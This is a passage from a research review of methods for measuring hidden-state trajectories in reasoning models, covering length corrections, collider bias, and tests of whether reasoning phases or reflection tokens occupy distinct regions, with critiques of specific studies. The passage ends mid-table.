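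If a model's correct traces all had 100 steps, its incorrect traces all had 400, and every path were a random walk of unit steps, net displacement divided by the number of steps $T$ would be about 0.10 for the correct traces and 0.05 for the incorrect ones. This ratio would separate the two groups with an AUROC of nearly 1, although both follow the same kind of random walk. *Tracing the Traces* and TRACED both divide net displacement by length, so their correctness scores may depend partly on length.

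The same issue arises on a smaller scale in *Diagnosing Harmful Continuation in Answer-Correct Long-CoT Training Traces* (2026), which measures the displacement between consecutive reasoning steps and divides it by the number of tokens to control for sentence length. This gives short sentences higher values unless displacement grows at least in proportion to the token count. The study also reports the undivided values, so readers can at least see what the division changed.

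### Estimating the effect of length from the data

Gjølbye and colleagues fitted the relation between trace length and directness separately for each model. They compared six reasoning models with baselines of the same family and size. Four of the reasoning models were trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's output: Qwen models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and a Llama model with 8 billion. QwQ-32B was trained with both imitation and reinforcement learning, and Phi-4-Reasoning was trained on output from OpenAI's o3-mini.

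The models attempted 500 competitive-programming problems, 500 mathematics problems and 500 Boolean satisfiability puzzles with 4 to 45 conditions each. Gjølbye and colleagues recorded hidden states every ten tokens at five layers. They scored the programs by running them against test cases.

To put difficulty on a continuous scale, they used the answers of 32 models and a Rasch model, a formula from educational testing. It gives model $j$ an ability $\theta_j$ and problem $i$ a difficulty $b_i$, and sets the chance of a correct answer at

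$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_j - b_i)}}.$$

A model whose ability equals a problem's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it, and a model one unit above that has a 73% chance. The resulting difficulties agreed moderately with outside labels, with rank correlations of 0.55 for the programming site's own ratings, 0.42 for the mathematics set's five levels and 0.56 for the number of conditions in a puzzle. All 32 models failed on 43 of the programming problems and 30 of the mathematics problems, so the scale can't order those by difficulty.

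The length correction has three steps:

1. For each problem, average directness and trace length $N$ over the model's attempts.
2. Within one model, one layer and one subject, fit the line $\bar{D}_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log N_i + \varepsilon_i$.
3. Correlate the leftover $\varepsilon_i$ with difficulty $b_i$, using ranks.

If the line predicts a directness of 0.030 for a problem with 10,000-token traces and the model's average on that problem is 0.035, the leftover is +0.005. The paths are more direct than their length would suggest, though they may still be far less direct than the paths for an easy problem. Measuring length in recorded points instead of tokens makes almost no difference, because there are about ten tokens per recorded point, and dividing length by a constant only shifts its logarithm by a fixed amount.

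### What changed after the correction

On programming problems, the median raw correlation between difficulty and directness in the reasoning models was −0.73, meaning that harder problems had much less direct paths. After correcting for trace length, the median was +0.41, and the correlation was positive in all six models. The baselines had a corrected median of −0.04.

The cleanest comparison involves R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and QwQ-32B, two 32-billion-weight reasoning models that were trained differently but share a baseline, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Removing the effect of trace length changed the correlation from −0.76 to +0.40 for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and from −0.70 to +0.41 for QwQ-32B, so the two corrected correlations are nearly the same. The baseline's correlation went from −0.25 to −0.14.

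The effect was much smaller in mathematics, where the median corrected correlation was +0.05 for reasoning models and −0.11 for baselines. Gjølbye and colleagues say the sign changes in all three subjects, which is a generous reading of the mathematics result, because +0.05 is close to zero and one of the six models, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, ended slightly below zero. In mathematics, the correction mostly removed a negative correlation stronger than −0.5.

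On the satisfiability puzzles, the corrected medians were +0.26 for reasoning models and +0.24 for baselines. Harder puzzles were associated with more direct paths for their length, even in models without reasoning training. The two groups differed clearly only on programming.

Gjølbye and colleagues applied the same correction to curvature variability, the standard deviation of Menger curvature along a path. On programming problems, the corrected correlation between curvature variability and difficulty was −0.52 for reasoning models and −0.02 for baselines, so the reasoning models' paths tended to bend more evenly on harder problems. The correlation was −0.07 for both groups on the puzzles, and the effects were small on mathematics problems.

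Length also distorts measures that have nothing to do with direction. For reasoning models on programming problems, the number of principal components needed to capture 90% of the variation along a path had a correlation of +0.65 with difficulty, which dropped to +0.18 after correcting for length. The correlation between difficulty and an estimate of dimension based on the distances between neighbouring states went from −0.41 to +0.03.

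### Does the formula matter?

A straight line against $\log N$ is only one possible correction, and it isn't the right shape even for a random walk. For exact random walks of 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 steps, the best-fitting line is too low at both ends and too high in the middle, leaving residuals of about +0.007, −0.004, −0.006, −0.002 and +0.006. These residuals depend entirely on length, yet their rank correlation with length is only −0.1. A rank correlation near zero is not enough to show that a correction has worked, so researchers also need to plot the residuals against length.

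Gjølbye and colleagues tried three alternatives. The first replaces $\log N$ with $N^{-1/2}$, the scaling expected of a random walk. The second fits $\log D$ against $\log N$, which lets $D$ vary as any power of $N$ and treats a 10% excess over the fit the same at every length. The third sorts problems into bins of similar trace length and compares them only within a bin, so it needs no formula relating $D$ to $N$.

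They report that the programming gap between reasoning models and baselines persists under all four corrections, though its size varies. But the corrections do not all agree with each other. For corrected directness, the $\log N$ results had a rank correlation of +0.96 with the $N^{-1/2}$ results, −0.003 with the log-log results and −0.62 with the binned results. If all six reasoning models ranked above all five baselines under two corrections, the rank correlation across those 11 models could not be lower than +0.50. So the two groups must overlap under the log-log and binned corrections, unless the reported correlations cover only the reasoning models or mix the three subjects. The programming result therefore has good support from the $\log N$ and $N^{-1/2}$ corrections, which are closely related, and uncertain support from the other two.

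Curvature variability looks steadier, with agreements of +0.96, +0.95 and +0.50, and Gjølbye and colleagues recommend it as the more robust measure. But the size of its effect depends on the correction. For reasoning models on programming problems, the median correlation was about −0.50 under $\log N$, −0.46 under $N^{-1/2}$ and −0.25 under log-log. With length-matched bins, which compare traces of similar length, it practically disappeared, at −0.02. The $\log N$ correction had also left curvature variability with a moderate negative correlation with length, so much of the −0.52 was probably an effect of length that the line had failed to remove.

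### Boundaries, prefixes and correctness

The gap on programming problems persisted under different rules for ending a baseline's trace and appeared at all five layers. It also remained when Gjølbye and colleagues removed traces that had hit the output limit. When they shuffled the difficulties among the problems, the real correlations for reasoning models lay at the extremes of those from the shuffled data, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

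Five attempts per problem were enough for a fairly stable estimate. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B made 30 attempts at each programming problem. The corrected correlation was +0.51 with all 30 attempts and averaged +0.44 across random subsets of five.

On programming problems, cutting the paths to the first 10% of the trace gave almost the same corrected correlation as using the whole trace in all six reasoning models. In mathematics, the correlation built up gradually in three of the six, and in Phi-4-Reasoning it started negative and crossed zero only after about two-thirds of the trace. So the paths for hard and easy programming problems already differ near the start, when the model may still be reading the problem and choosing a method.

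Gjølbye and colleagues also repeated the analysis on correct and incorrect traces separately. The table gives the median corrected correlation between difficulty and directness.

| Problems | Models | All traces | Correct only | Incorrect only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Reasoning | +0.41 | +0.40 | +0.10 |
| Programming | Baseline | −0.04 | −0.11 | 0.00 |
| Mathematics | Reasoning | +0.05 | +0.03 | −0.02 |
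| Mathematics | Baseline | −0.11 | +0.05 | −0.03 |
| Satisfiability | Reasoning | +0.26 | +0.51 | +0.31 |
| Satisfiability | Baseline | +0.24 | +0.23 | +0.16 |

The programming gap remains in both subsets, but among incorrect traces it shrinks to 0.10. Most of the effect therefore comes from problems that the model solved. On the puzzles, the reasoning models' correlation is higher in each subset than in the two combined, which would happen if failed traces were less direct for their length and made up more of the attempts at hard puzzles. Success and difficulty are hard to separate in these data. They remain related even within a subset, since a problem that a model solves once in five attempts is harder than one it always solves.

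### Difficulty probes and behaviour labels

Reasoning models do not represent difficulty more clearly than baselines, at least not in a form a linear probe can read, so this does not explain the geometric gap. Gjølbye and colleagues trained linear probes to predict a problem's difficulty from the hidden state at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. On programming problems, the probes did about equally well on reasoning models and baselines. Probes on states from the traces did slightly worse on the reasoning models. On the puzzles, these probes explained 16 to 33% of the variation in difficulty for reasoning models and 36 to 50% for baselines, although the two groups had almost the same corrected correlation.

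The behaviour labels gave a more suggestive result. The three language models that labelled the traces marked corrections, changes of strategy, expressions of uncertainty and checks of a result. They had no information about difficulty or correctness. Their sentence labels agreed well (a Cohen's kappa of 0.72, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), although two of the three models were also baselines in the study.

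Gjølbye and colleagues then estimated how much of the link between difficulty and corrected directness each behaviour could account for statistically.

| Model | Strategy shifting | Uncertainty | Self-correction | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 82% | 98% | −1% | −24% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 71% | 91% | <1% | −32% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 145% | 141% | −5% | −7% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 135% | 127% | <1% | −9% |
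| QwQ-32B | 28% | 12% | −7% | −27% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 30% | −6% | −3% | 85% |

These percentages can exceed 100% because the part of the link that runs through strategy shifting and the rest of the link can have opposite signs. If those parts are 0.56 and −0.16, the total link is 0.40, and strategy shifting "accounts for" 140% of it. In the four models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, the problems that produced more changes of strategy and more expressions of doubt also had more direct paths for their length, although the word "direct" suggests the opposite.

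The pattern doesn't hold in the other two models, so it may be specific to DeepSeek-R1's writing style. The labels and the paths come from the same text, and a sentence such as "Let me try a different approach" changes the hidden states whether or not the model changes its method. Gjølbye and colleagues also compared 100-token windows within a trace. In five of seven models, windows with many strategy shifts differed in directness from windows with few, but the differences were small. Most of the association comes from differences between problems. The geometric signal is also present in the first tenth of a trace, so later changes of strategy can't be its only source.

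### An attempt to change the path's shape

Gjølbye and colleagues next tested, mainly in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, whether the direction a probe uses to read difficulty also controls the shape of the path. Removing that direction from the recorded states changed the corrected correlation by less than 0.03% at every layer tested. On programming problems, they then removed more directions until a probe could explain only 1.2% of the variation in difficulty, down from 21.5%. The correlation went from 0.4829 to 0.4828.

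This evidence is weaker than it looks, because directness uses distances across all 3,584 dimensions, and deleting a handful of them hardly changes any distance unless the path moves mostly along those few. The result shows that the path's shape doesn't come from the difficulty direction, but the model could still use that direction when generating text.

The researchers used steering to test that second possibility. At each token of the trace, they added the difficulty direction to the hidden state at one of nine strengths, from three standard deviations below to three above. They did the same with a random direction and with one perpendicular to the difficulty direction. The corrected correlation ranged from 0.36 to 0.53 for the difficulty direction, 0.26 to 0.43 for the random one and 0.32 to 0.49 for the perpendicular one. It did not rise or fall steadily with strength for any of the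 three directions, and trace length stayed within 5%.

At a steering strength of zero, the three conditions are identical, yet their correlations were 0.53, 0.37 and 0.32. Repeating the same experiment therefore produced differences of about 0.2, roughly as large as any the steering produced, so the experiment could not have detected a moderate effect. Adding a constant vector also moves every point of the path by the same amount, which leaves all speeds, angles and distances at that layer unchanged. It can change the path's shape only indirectly, by altering later computation or what the model writes next. The reported mean lengths of 38,000 to 41,000 tokens are also puzzling, because they exceed the study's stated limit of 32,768.

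Gjølbye and colleagues conclude that the difficulty direction has no causal role in the path's shape, but their experiments rule out little more than a large effect of steering in one 7-billion-parameter model. An attempt to transfer behaviour directions from this model to its baseline also had no consistent effect on the correlation, accuracy, length or behaviour. Most of the transferred directions didn't track the behaviour they were meant to represent, so the transfer may have failed.

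### When length is a consequence

Regression on length works best when length varies for reasons unrelated to what is being studied. In reasoning traces the two are usually related, because a model writes more when a problem is hard or when it retries after a mistake.

If a failing model keeps repeating the same steps, its path becomes less direct and its trace gets longer. Correcting for length then removes part of the effect that researchers want to detect. They can still use the corrected measure to test whether the path's shape adds any information beyond the token count, but not whether failed and successful paths differ.

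Correcting for length can also create a relation where none existed. Suppose a trace's length in thousands of tokens is the problem's difficulty plus the amount of wandering, and only wandering reduces directness. A hard problem with difficulty 2 and wandering 1 gives a 3,000-token trace, and so does an easy problem with difficulty 1 and wandering 2. Among traces of 3,000 tokens, the hard problem has the more direct path, although difficulty has no effect on directness. Statisticians call this collider bias. It arises from comparing cases that match on a shared consequence, here length, so comparing traces within length-matched bins introduces it as much as regression does.

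This bias would push the programming result in the direction that Gjølbye and colleagues found. It would also be weaker in models whose trace length depends less on difficulty. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct may be such a model, since its raw correlation on programming problems is low. Nobody has shown that collider bias produced the gap between reasoning models and baselines, but the correction can't rule it out.

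A smaller problem comes from correcting in two steps. The first regression contains only length, so it attributes to length any effect that length and difficulty share. If the correlation between difficulty and log length is $r$, the estimated slope for difficulty is multiplied by $1 - r^2$, which leaves 36% of it when $r = 0.8$. The sign stays correct, but the slope shrinks more for models whose trace length follows difficulty closely.

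Putting all the variables in one regression avoids this shrinkage. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) does this for text features, such as the density of hedging words. Its regression includes correctness, log length, the model and the question, so it compares right and wrong answers to the same question. On one of two sets of tasks, wrong answers still came with more hedging. The same design would suit path measures, although it doesn't remove collider bias.

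Another option is to measure the same number of points in every trace, which removes the mechanical effect of length without a formula. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) uses fixed-size sliding windows on a model's token-by-token confidence to separate the effect of position in the trace from that of how much of the trace is observed. For hidden-state paths, a window of 100 points would make a random walk's directness about 0.10 regardless of the full trace's length. But the window might cover all of a short trace and only the opening of a long one, so researchers would be comparing different kinds of reasoning.

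Tasks that should show no effect are a useful test of any length correction. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) applied a score for hidden multi-step reasoning to single-step arithmetic and factual lookup, which need no such reasoning. Without a length adjustment, the score was significantly positive in five of eight tests. With the adjustment, it was significantly positive in one, but that result did not replicate and was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

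### A procedure for reporting

Gjølbye and colleagues recommend reporting raw and corrected results together and checking whether the corrected measure still depends on trace length.

1. Give the trace boundaries, output limit, recording interval and layers, along with the range of trace lengths in each group.
2. Report the raw measure, and next to it how well trace length alone does the same job.
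3. Correct for length within each model and layer, using at least two formulas and one method without a formula, such as matched bins or fixed windows. Report the size of the effect under each.
4. Plot what remains against length, since a rank correlation can miss a curve.
5. For claims about difficulty, put length and difficulty in one regression. For claims about correctness, compare attempts at the same question.
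6. Replace every path with a simulated random walk of the same length and repeat the whole analysis. Any relation that still appears comes from the method.

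## Dividing a trace into phases and testing whether they occupy distinct regions

Whole-path measures treat a trace as one object, but its function can change several times. When a model goes from one phase to the next, its hidden states may move to a different region, or they may stay in the same region while only the wording changes. Researchers test this either by labelling the text and checking whether hidden states with different labels occupy different regions, or by grouping the hidden states and then reading the text in each group.

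### Labels first or clusters first

In the label-based approach, researchers split traces into sentences or paragraphs, assign each a category such as exploring, calculating or verifying, and train a linear probe to predict the category from the hidden state. This approach can find only phases defined in advance, and errors in the labels carry over into its results.

Most studies that start from the states use k-means. Researchers choose a number k, and the algorithm places k centres among the states. It assigns each state to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its states, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Researchers then read the text in each cluster and name it. They don't have to define the phases beforehand, but k-means returns k clusters for any data, even a smooth cloud with no gaps. A plausible name is also weak evidence that a cluster is a distinct phase,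 because people are good at thinking of names for groups of sentences.

### What else can separate the states

Phases tend to come in a similar order. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (2025) labelled the text of traces and found that analysis and exploration decline as a trace goes on, execution is concentrated in the middle, and verification rises towards the end. A probe that detects only a sentence's position in the trace can therefore appear to detect verification. Suppose 20 of a trace's 100 sentences verify something, and 16 of those are among the last 20. A rule that labels the last 20 sentences "verifying" and the rest "not verifying" would be right for 92 of the 100 without using their content.

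Formatting, wording and the question itself can have the same effect, and each needs its own control.

| What separates the states | Example | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Verification mostly comes late | Compare different functions at the same position, and report how well position alone predicts the label |
| Formatting | States before a heading differ from states inside an equation | Remove the required layout, or compare only states at identical tokens |
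| Wording | Reflections often start with "Wait" | Reword the text but keep its function, then record the states again |
| Question | Hard questions lead to more reflection | Compare phases within a trace, and test on new questions |

Shuffling the labels is a common extra check that shows how well a probe can score by fitting noise. It doesn't replace the other checks, because shuffling also breaks the link between label and position, so a probe that relies entirely on position will fail on shuffled labels too.

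### Numbered steps in three versions of Llama

Sun and colleagues labeled each step by its number. They compared three versions of Llama 3.1 8B: the base model, trained only to predict text; the instruction-tuned version; and R1-Distill, a reasoning model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. For each step number, they trained a probe to distinguish the states just before that step's marker from all the other recorded states.

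Step 1 was separable with an accuracy above 0.99 at every layer of all three models, which is unsurprising because its state comes right at the end of the prompt. Step 2 reached that accuracy by layer 2. Later steps needed more layers. For Step 5, accuracy at layer 0 was between 0.58 and 0.77 depending on the model, and it passed 0.90 only after layer 6.

These are yes-or-no accuracies, which can make a probe for a rare step look more reliable than it is. If 10% of states precede Step 5, and the probe correctly classifies 90% of those and 90% of the rest, then half of the states it labels as preceding Step 5 do not.

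Probes trained on one model also worked on the others. The table gives the accuracy at the best layer for each combination. Accuracy for step 1 was 1.00 throughout.

| Trained on | Tested on | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Final-answer marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | R1-Distill | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Instruct | Base | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| R1-Distill | Instruct | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
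| R1-Distill | Base | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Base | Instruct | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Base | R1-Distill | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

Choosing the best of 32 layers somewhat inflates the figures. Averaged over all layers, the lowest is 0.77. Still, the three models clearly arrange the steps in a similar way, and the base model does so without any instruction or reasoning training.

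The probes also transferred to answers written without a required layout, with best-layer accuracies of 0.83 to 0.93. They were about as accurate on answers without "Step" headings as on answers with them. Probes trained on shuffled labels had an average accuracy of 0.59. On competition mathematics and on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, accuracy was at least 0.85 for every step.

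Sun and colleagues conclude that the regions reflect genuine progress in reasoning. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that the model tracks how many segments it has written, which it needs to do to number the next heading. The free-form answers show that the probe doesn't depend entirely on the headings, but it could still rely on position, because later paragraphs have more text and more breaks before them.

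The difference in solution length favours the counting explanation. The instruction-tuned model typically writes four steps and the base model six, so Step 4 is usually the last step for the instruction-tuned model but a middle step for the base model. The Step 4 probe still transfers from the instruction-tuned model to the base model with an accuracy of 0.95, which we would expect if it tracked the step number but not if it tracked how close the solution is to completion.

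A step's number does not show whether the step explores or verifies. Step 3 may set up an equation in one solution and check an answer in another, and the probes put both in the same class. To test whether verification occupies a distinct region, researchers would have to compare steps that have the same number but different functions.

### The region associated with ending

Reasoning training made the state just before the final-answer marker more separable at layer 0, with an accuracy above 0.99 in R1-Distill, compared with 0.93 in the base model and 0.80 in the instruction-tuned one. Sun and colleagues describe this as faster convergence towards a region associated with ending the trace. "Faster" here means in earlier layers. R1-Distill takes more steps on average than the instruction-tuned model (6.9 against 4.5). However, its Steps 3 to 5 were less separable than in the other two models.

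A sign of finished reasoning at layer 0 is surprising, because the model has done at most one round of attention and the state still mostly reflects its own token. If R1-Distill nearly always writes the same characters before the marker, and seldom writes them before a step, formatting alone could produce the 0.99. This possibility doesn't affect the finding that the base model already has step regions, because those regions become clearer in deeper layers.

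### Clusters that follow position by construction

Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, started from the states instead. They had three instruction-tuned models with about 2 to 7 billion weights answer questions in marked steps. For step $t$, they put the hidden states of its tokens into a matrix $X_t$ and added its products to a running total:

$$G_t = G_{t-1} + X_t^\top X_t.$$

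Yu and colleagues described each step by the 64 largest eigenvalues of $G_t$, which measure how much the states so far extend along their main directions. They used k-means to sort the steps into five clusters. They then counted how often each cluster followed each of the others and treated the counts as a Markov chain, a model in which the next cluster depends only on the current one.

When the clusters for questions about everyday social situations were named by hand, solutions usually moved from describing the scenario to evaluating the options to giving a final answer. A simulation of the Markov chain put the clusters in the right order in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset.

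The running total undermines this result. Adding $X_t^\top X_t$ can never lower an eigenvalue, so the numbers grow from step to step whatever the text is about. K-means will tend to split such data into early, middle and late steps, and a chain fitted to clusters that mostly follow one another in order will reproduce that order. The average positions of the five clusters for the Llama model show how little the subject matters:

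| Questions | Earliest cluster | Second | Third | Fourth | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social situations | 1.16 | 1.58 | 2.14 | 3.09 | 6.47 |
| Common sense | 1.18 | 1.65 | 2.07 | 3.06 | 6.46 |
| Grade-school mathematics | 1.17 | 1.56 | 2.06 | 3.15 | 6.50 |

The clusters fall at the same places in arithmetic and in social questions, which would be unlikely if they were functions such as framing a problem or weighing options. Their names also fit poorly. Yu and colleagues call the third cluster "answer synthesis" but describe it as comparing options with the context, and they call the last one "detailed option evaluation" but describe it as drawing a conclusion. Using only the current step's matrix, scaled for its number of tokens, would remove the build-up across steps.

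### Clusters of questions and of solutions

Some clusters that look like phases of reasoning are actually groups of questions. *The Geometry of Thought* (Anderson, 2026) compared an 8B and a 70B Llama model on law, science, code and mathematics. Code had the clearest clusters. Its silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is near 0 when clusters overlap, rose from 0.13 in the 8B model to 0.42 in the 70B model, and the best number of clusters rose from two to five. Anderson interprets the clusters as separate programming strategies.

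But the clustering used only the state at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The five clusters therefore group 164 programming problems, and might reflect the type of task or the wording of its description.

The comparison across subjects has the same limit. For legal questions, the number of principal components needed to capture 95% of the variation fell from 501 in the smaller model to 274 in the larger one, a drop Anderson calls "crystallization". The number stayed at about 236 for science and exactly 501 for mathematics. It is 501 in three of the eight conditions, which looks more like a ceiling in the calculation than a property of law and mathematics. Sample size also limits the number, since 164 programming problems can't vary in more than 163 dimensions.

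One of Anderson's measures, the average cosine between consecutive steps, uses the whole path. It was about −0.4 in every subject and both models, which Anderson reads as a universal oscillation. That corresponds to a turning angle of about 114 degrees, close to the 120 degrees that unordered points around a centre would give.

Paths can also be grouped by the solution they lead to. *Answer Probing-Guided Search for Diverse Solution Exploration of LLMs* (Fang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers to make 24. The researchers collected 512 responses from Qwen3-8B to each of 204 problems and sorted them by the arithmetic of the answer. They tested whether two responses with the same solution were more alike than two with different solutions, measuring similarity with either averaged hidden states or text embeddings, which are vectors from a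 separate model trained to place similar texts close together.

| Compared | AUROC, text embeddings | AUROC, hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Whole responses | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Answers only | 0.95 | 0.92 |

Hidden states have no real advantage by these scores. Neither method distinguishes whole responses much better than guessing, but both do well on the answers, where the arithmetic is written out.

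Fang and colleagues base their case for hidden states on plots of how responses develop. They cut each response at every tenth of its length and averaged the partial responses that led to the same solution. The hidden-state paths started close together and spread apart, while the text-embedding paths overlapped for most of the way. Averaging many responses brings out small differences between groups, so individual paths may still overlap heavily. In a practical test, they made the model answer early from unfinished attempts and kept the attempts whose answers had dissimilar hidden states. In chemistry and software testing, this produced more varied results than selecting by text embeddings.

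*Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic* (2026) uses a better design for ruling out the effect of wording. It clusters whole solutions without labels, then compares the effect of requesting a different approach in the prompt with the effect of only paraphrasing the prompt. If clusters follow the approach, requesting a different one should move solutions between clusters much more than paraphrasing does. The same design could be used within a trace.

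### Execution, reflection and transition

*SEAL* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied the longer traces of reasoning models. It split each trace at its blank lines and sorted the resulting "thoughts" by keyword into three types. A thought is a transition if it starts with "Alternatively" or contains a phrase such as "another approach", and a reflection if it starts with "Wait" or contains a phrase such as "make sure" or "let me check". All other thoughts are execution.

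Hidden states from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B were taken at each thought's paragraph break on 500 competition problems and plotted with t-SNE, a method that draws high-dimensional points on a plane while trying to keep close neighbours together. At layer 20 of 28, execution thoughts hardly overlapped with reflections and transitions, which lay close to each other. Early layers mixed all three.

The plots suggest that the phases occupy distinct regions, but t-SNE can exaggerate gaps, and the plots cover only one small model. A probe's accuracy on new traces would be stronger evidence. The use of keywords to label the thoughts is a bigger problem. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) describes the recorded token as the break that closes each thought, so the model has already processed the keyword, such as "Wait", that determined the label. The states may separate because they still encode that word.

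The categories are also rough. "We make sure x is positive" is labeled as reflection even in a routine calculation, and "Putting 10 back in gives 100" is labeled as execution even though it checks a result. A first attempt at a method usually contains none of the keywords, so most exploration is labeled as execution.

Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested the keyword labels by regenerating text. They took 541 points where keywords had marked a reflection or transition, and had the model continue ten times from the text before each one. The behaviour returned in about one in six continuations on average, and at 93.3% of the points it returned in at most two of the ten.

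Their result shows that the text before a reflection seldom determines whether the reflection will happen. They conclude that most keyword matches don't mark a genuine behaviour, but this goes too far, because a model that reflects one time in six from a given point may still really be reflecting on that occasion. The result also makes it hard to choose where to record the hidden state. Before the keyword, whether the model will reflect is often still undetermined, and after it, the state contains the keyword.

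Zhuang and colleagues also point out that reflections and execution thoughts occur at systematically different places in a trace, and that the difference between the average states of the two types includes information about the question. They estimated four directions from states recorded on the questions alone and removed them. This reduces some of the question's influence but does not directly address position.

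Trace length can confound methods that don't rely on keywords. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each state as a combination of a few learned directions, on states from individual sentences. The directions for reflection and backtracking fell in separate regions, but the autoencoder also captured response length, with separate clusters for long and short traces.

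### Phases in long traces

In *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) give the most detailed picture of phases in a long trace. At each token, a small network compresses the middle-layer states so far of GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model, into 128 numbers. They trained it so that the current 128 numbers predict the next 128. Details of individual tokens change too fast to predict, so the compression tends to keep features that change slowly. They then used k-means to sort the compressed states into 64 clusters, merged these into 12 groups, and had GPT-5.4 name the groups from samples of text.

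In one trace that the network hadn't seen, the model restated the problem, then alternated between algebra and a group named "disambiguation", which included phrases such as "Wait, we already added 6". It then tried candidate values in short bursts of verification before reaching a conclusion. Applying the same clustering to raw hidden states gave groups that switched at seemingly arbitrary tokens and depended largely on the words. In a separate test on a much smaller model, raw states for the word "and" clustered together across unrelated scenes, while compressed states clustered by scene.

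That comparison is good evidence that wording dominates raw states and that compression reduces its influence. It is less certain that the groups are phases. The verification group includes a cluster named "factor exponent bookkeeping", which is active when the model adds the numbers from 1 to 11 one at a time, so the group may respond to arithmetic in general. The disambiguation group includes a cluster for recalling known formulas. Position in the trace also changes slowly, so the compression may preserve it.

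Ustaomeroglu and Qu also had language models describe 100 traces, once from the text and once from the sequence of groups, and had other models rate how well the two descriptions matched. The average rating was 5.74 out of 10, compared with 4.86 and 3.52 for two kinds of sparse autoencoder. Almost any mathematics trace involves setting up, calculating and concluding, so descriptions of two different traces could also match to some degree, and their score would be a useful baseline.

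Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, looked for phases in how hidden states move. They recorded the hidden state at the last token of every sentence, compressed these states, and assumed that the model is always in one of a few regimes, each with its own linear rule for predicting the next state. *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* (2025) had earlier fitted four such regimes and interpreted them as phases such as decomposition, synthesis and exploration.

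Harrasse and colleagues compared four pairs of base and reasoning models. Their main result is that reasoning models have a more differentiated "transition structure", meaning their probabilities of moving between regimes are further from uniform. Each cell in the table lists the base model first and the reasoning model second. The last column is this report's own calculation from the two columns after the model names.

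| Models | Regimes in use | Chance of staying | Transition structure | Chance of staying − 1/regimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 4.60, 4.65 | 0.70, 0.82 | 0.48, 0.60 | 0.48, 0.60 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 2.60, 5.30 | 0.78, 0.79 | 0.39, 0.61 | 0.40, 0.60 |
| Qwen 14B | 3.00, 5.80 | 0.78, 0.77 | 0.43, 0.58 | 0.45, 0.60 |
| Qwen 32B | 5.25, 5.59 | 0.74, 0.79 | 0.55, 0.60 | 0.55, 0.61 |

The last two columns agree to within 0.02. With K regimes, if a model is likely to stay in its current regime and each possible switch has a probability below 1/K, the distance from uniform equals the probability of staying minus 1/K, regardless of which regime follows which. The reported difference therefore means that reasoning models stay in a regime longer or use more regimes. It isn't evidence that they move between phases in a more organised order, such as from exploring to verifying.

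The increase in stay length is clearest in the Llama pair, where the average rises from about 3.3 sentences to 5.6. The base models' regimes also persist, which fits Sun and colleagues' finding that much of the organisation exists before reasoning training.

Harrasse and colleagues used better controls than most studies in this area. The difference between base and reasoning models remained when they used only problems that both models had solved, and when they stopped training the compression to place neighbouring sentences close together, since that training could itself have created persistence. Shuffling the sentences sharply reduced persistence, but shuffling also destroys gradual drift, so this result alone doesn't show that the regimes are distinct. Several regimes did predict the next state better than a single linear rule, which is some evidence against drift alone.

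The evidence that exploration and verification occupy distinct regions is weak. It comes mostly from keyword labels and a group that may respond to arithmetic instead in the case of verification, and from names given to clusters after the fact in the case of exploration. A stronger test would compare exploring and verifying sentences at the same position in the same traces, after paraphrasing them to remove words such as "Wait" and "check". Researchers could start with the public archive from Gjølbye and colleagues, but they would need new recordings for the paraphrased text.

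## Measuring shifts at reflection and backtracking tokens

Researchers can line up many traces at a word such as "Wait" because it has an exact position, whereas the boundaries of a reasoning phase are often uncertain. They can then check whether the hidden-state path speeds up or turns at that word. The main difficulty is telling a change in the reasoning apart from the effect of the new word itself.

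### Lining up traces at an event

Number the tokens around each event so that "Wait" is at position 0, the token before it at −1 and the token after it at +1. Researchers compute the speed and turning angle at each position, then subtract the same measures taken around a control word. If event $i$ is at token $\tau_i$ and its control word is at token $c_i$, the average difference in speed over $n$ events is

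$$E_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(s_{\tau_i+k} - s_{c_i+k}\right),$$

where $k$ is the position relative to the event. The formula for turning angle is the same, with $\theta$ in place of $s$.

The control word should open a sentence, as "So" and "Now" often do, because the start of any sentence may shift the hidden-state path. It should also follow the same kind of token, such as a paragraph break, and come from a similar position in the same trace, which holds the question constant. Measuring over windows of equal size removes the mechanical effect of trace length.

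Here is an invented example with average speeds:

| Opening word | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
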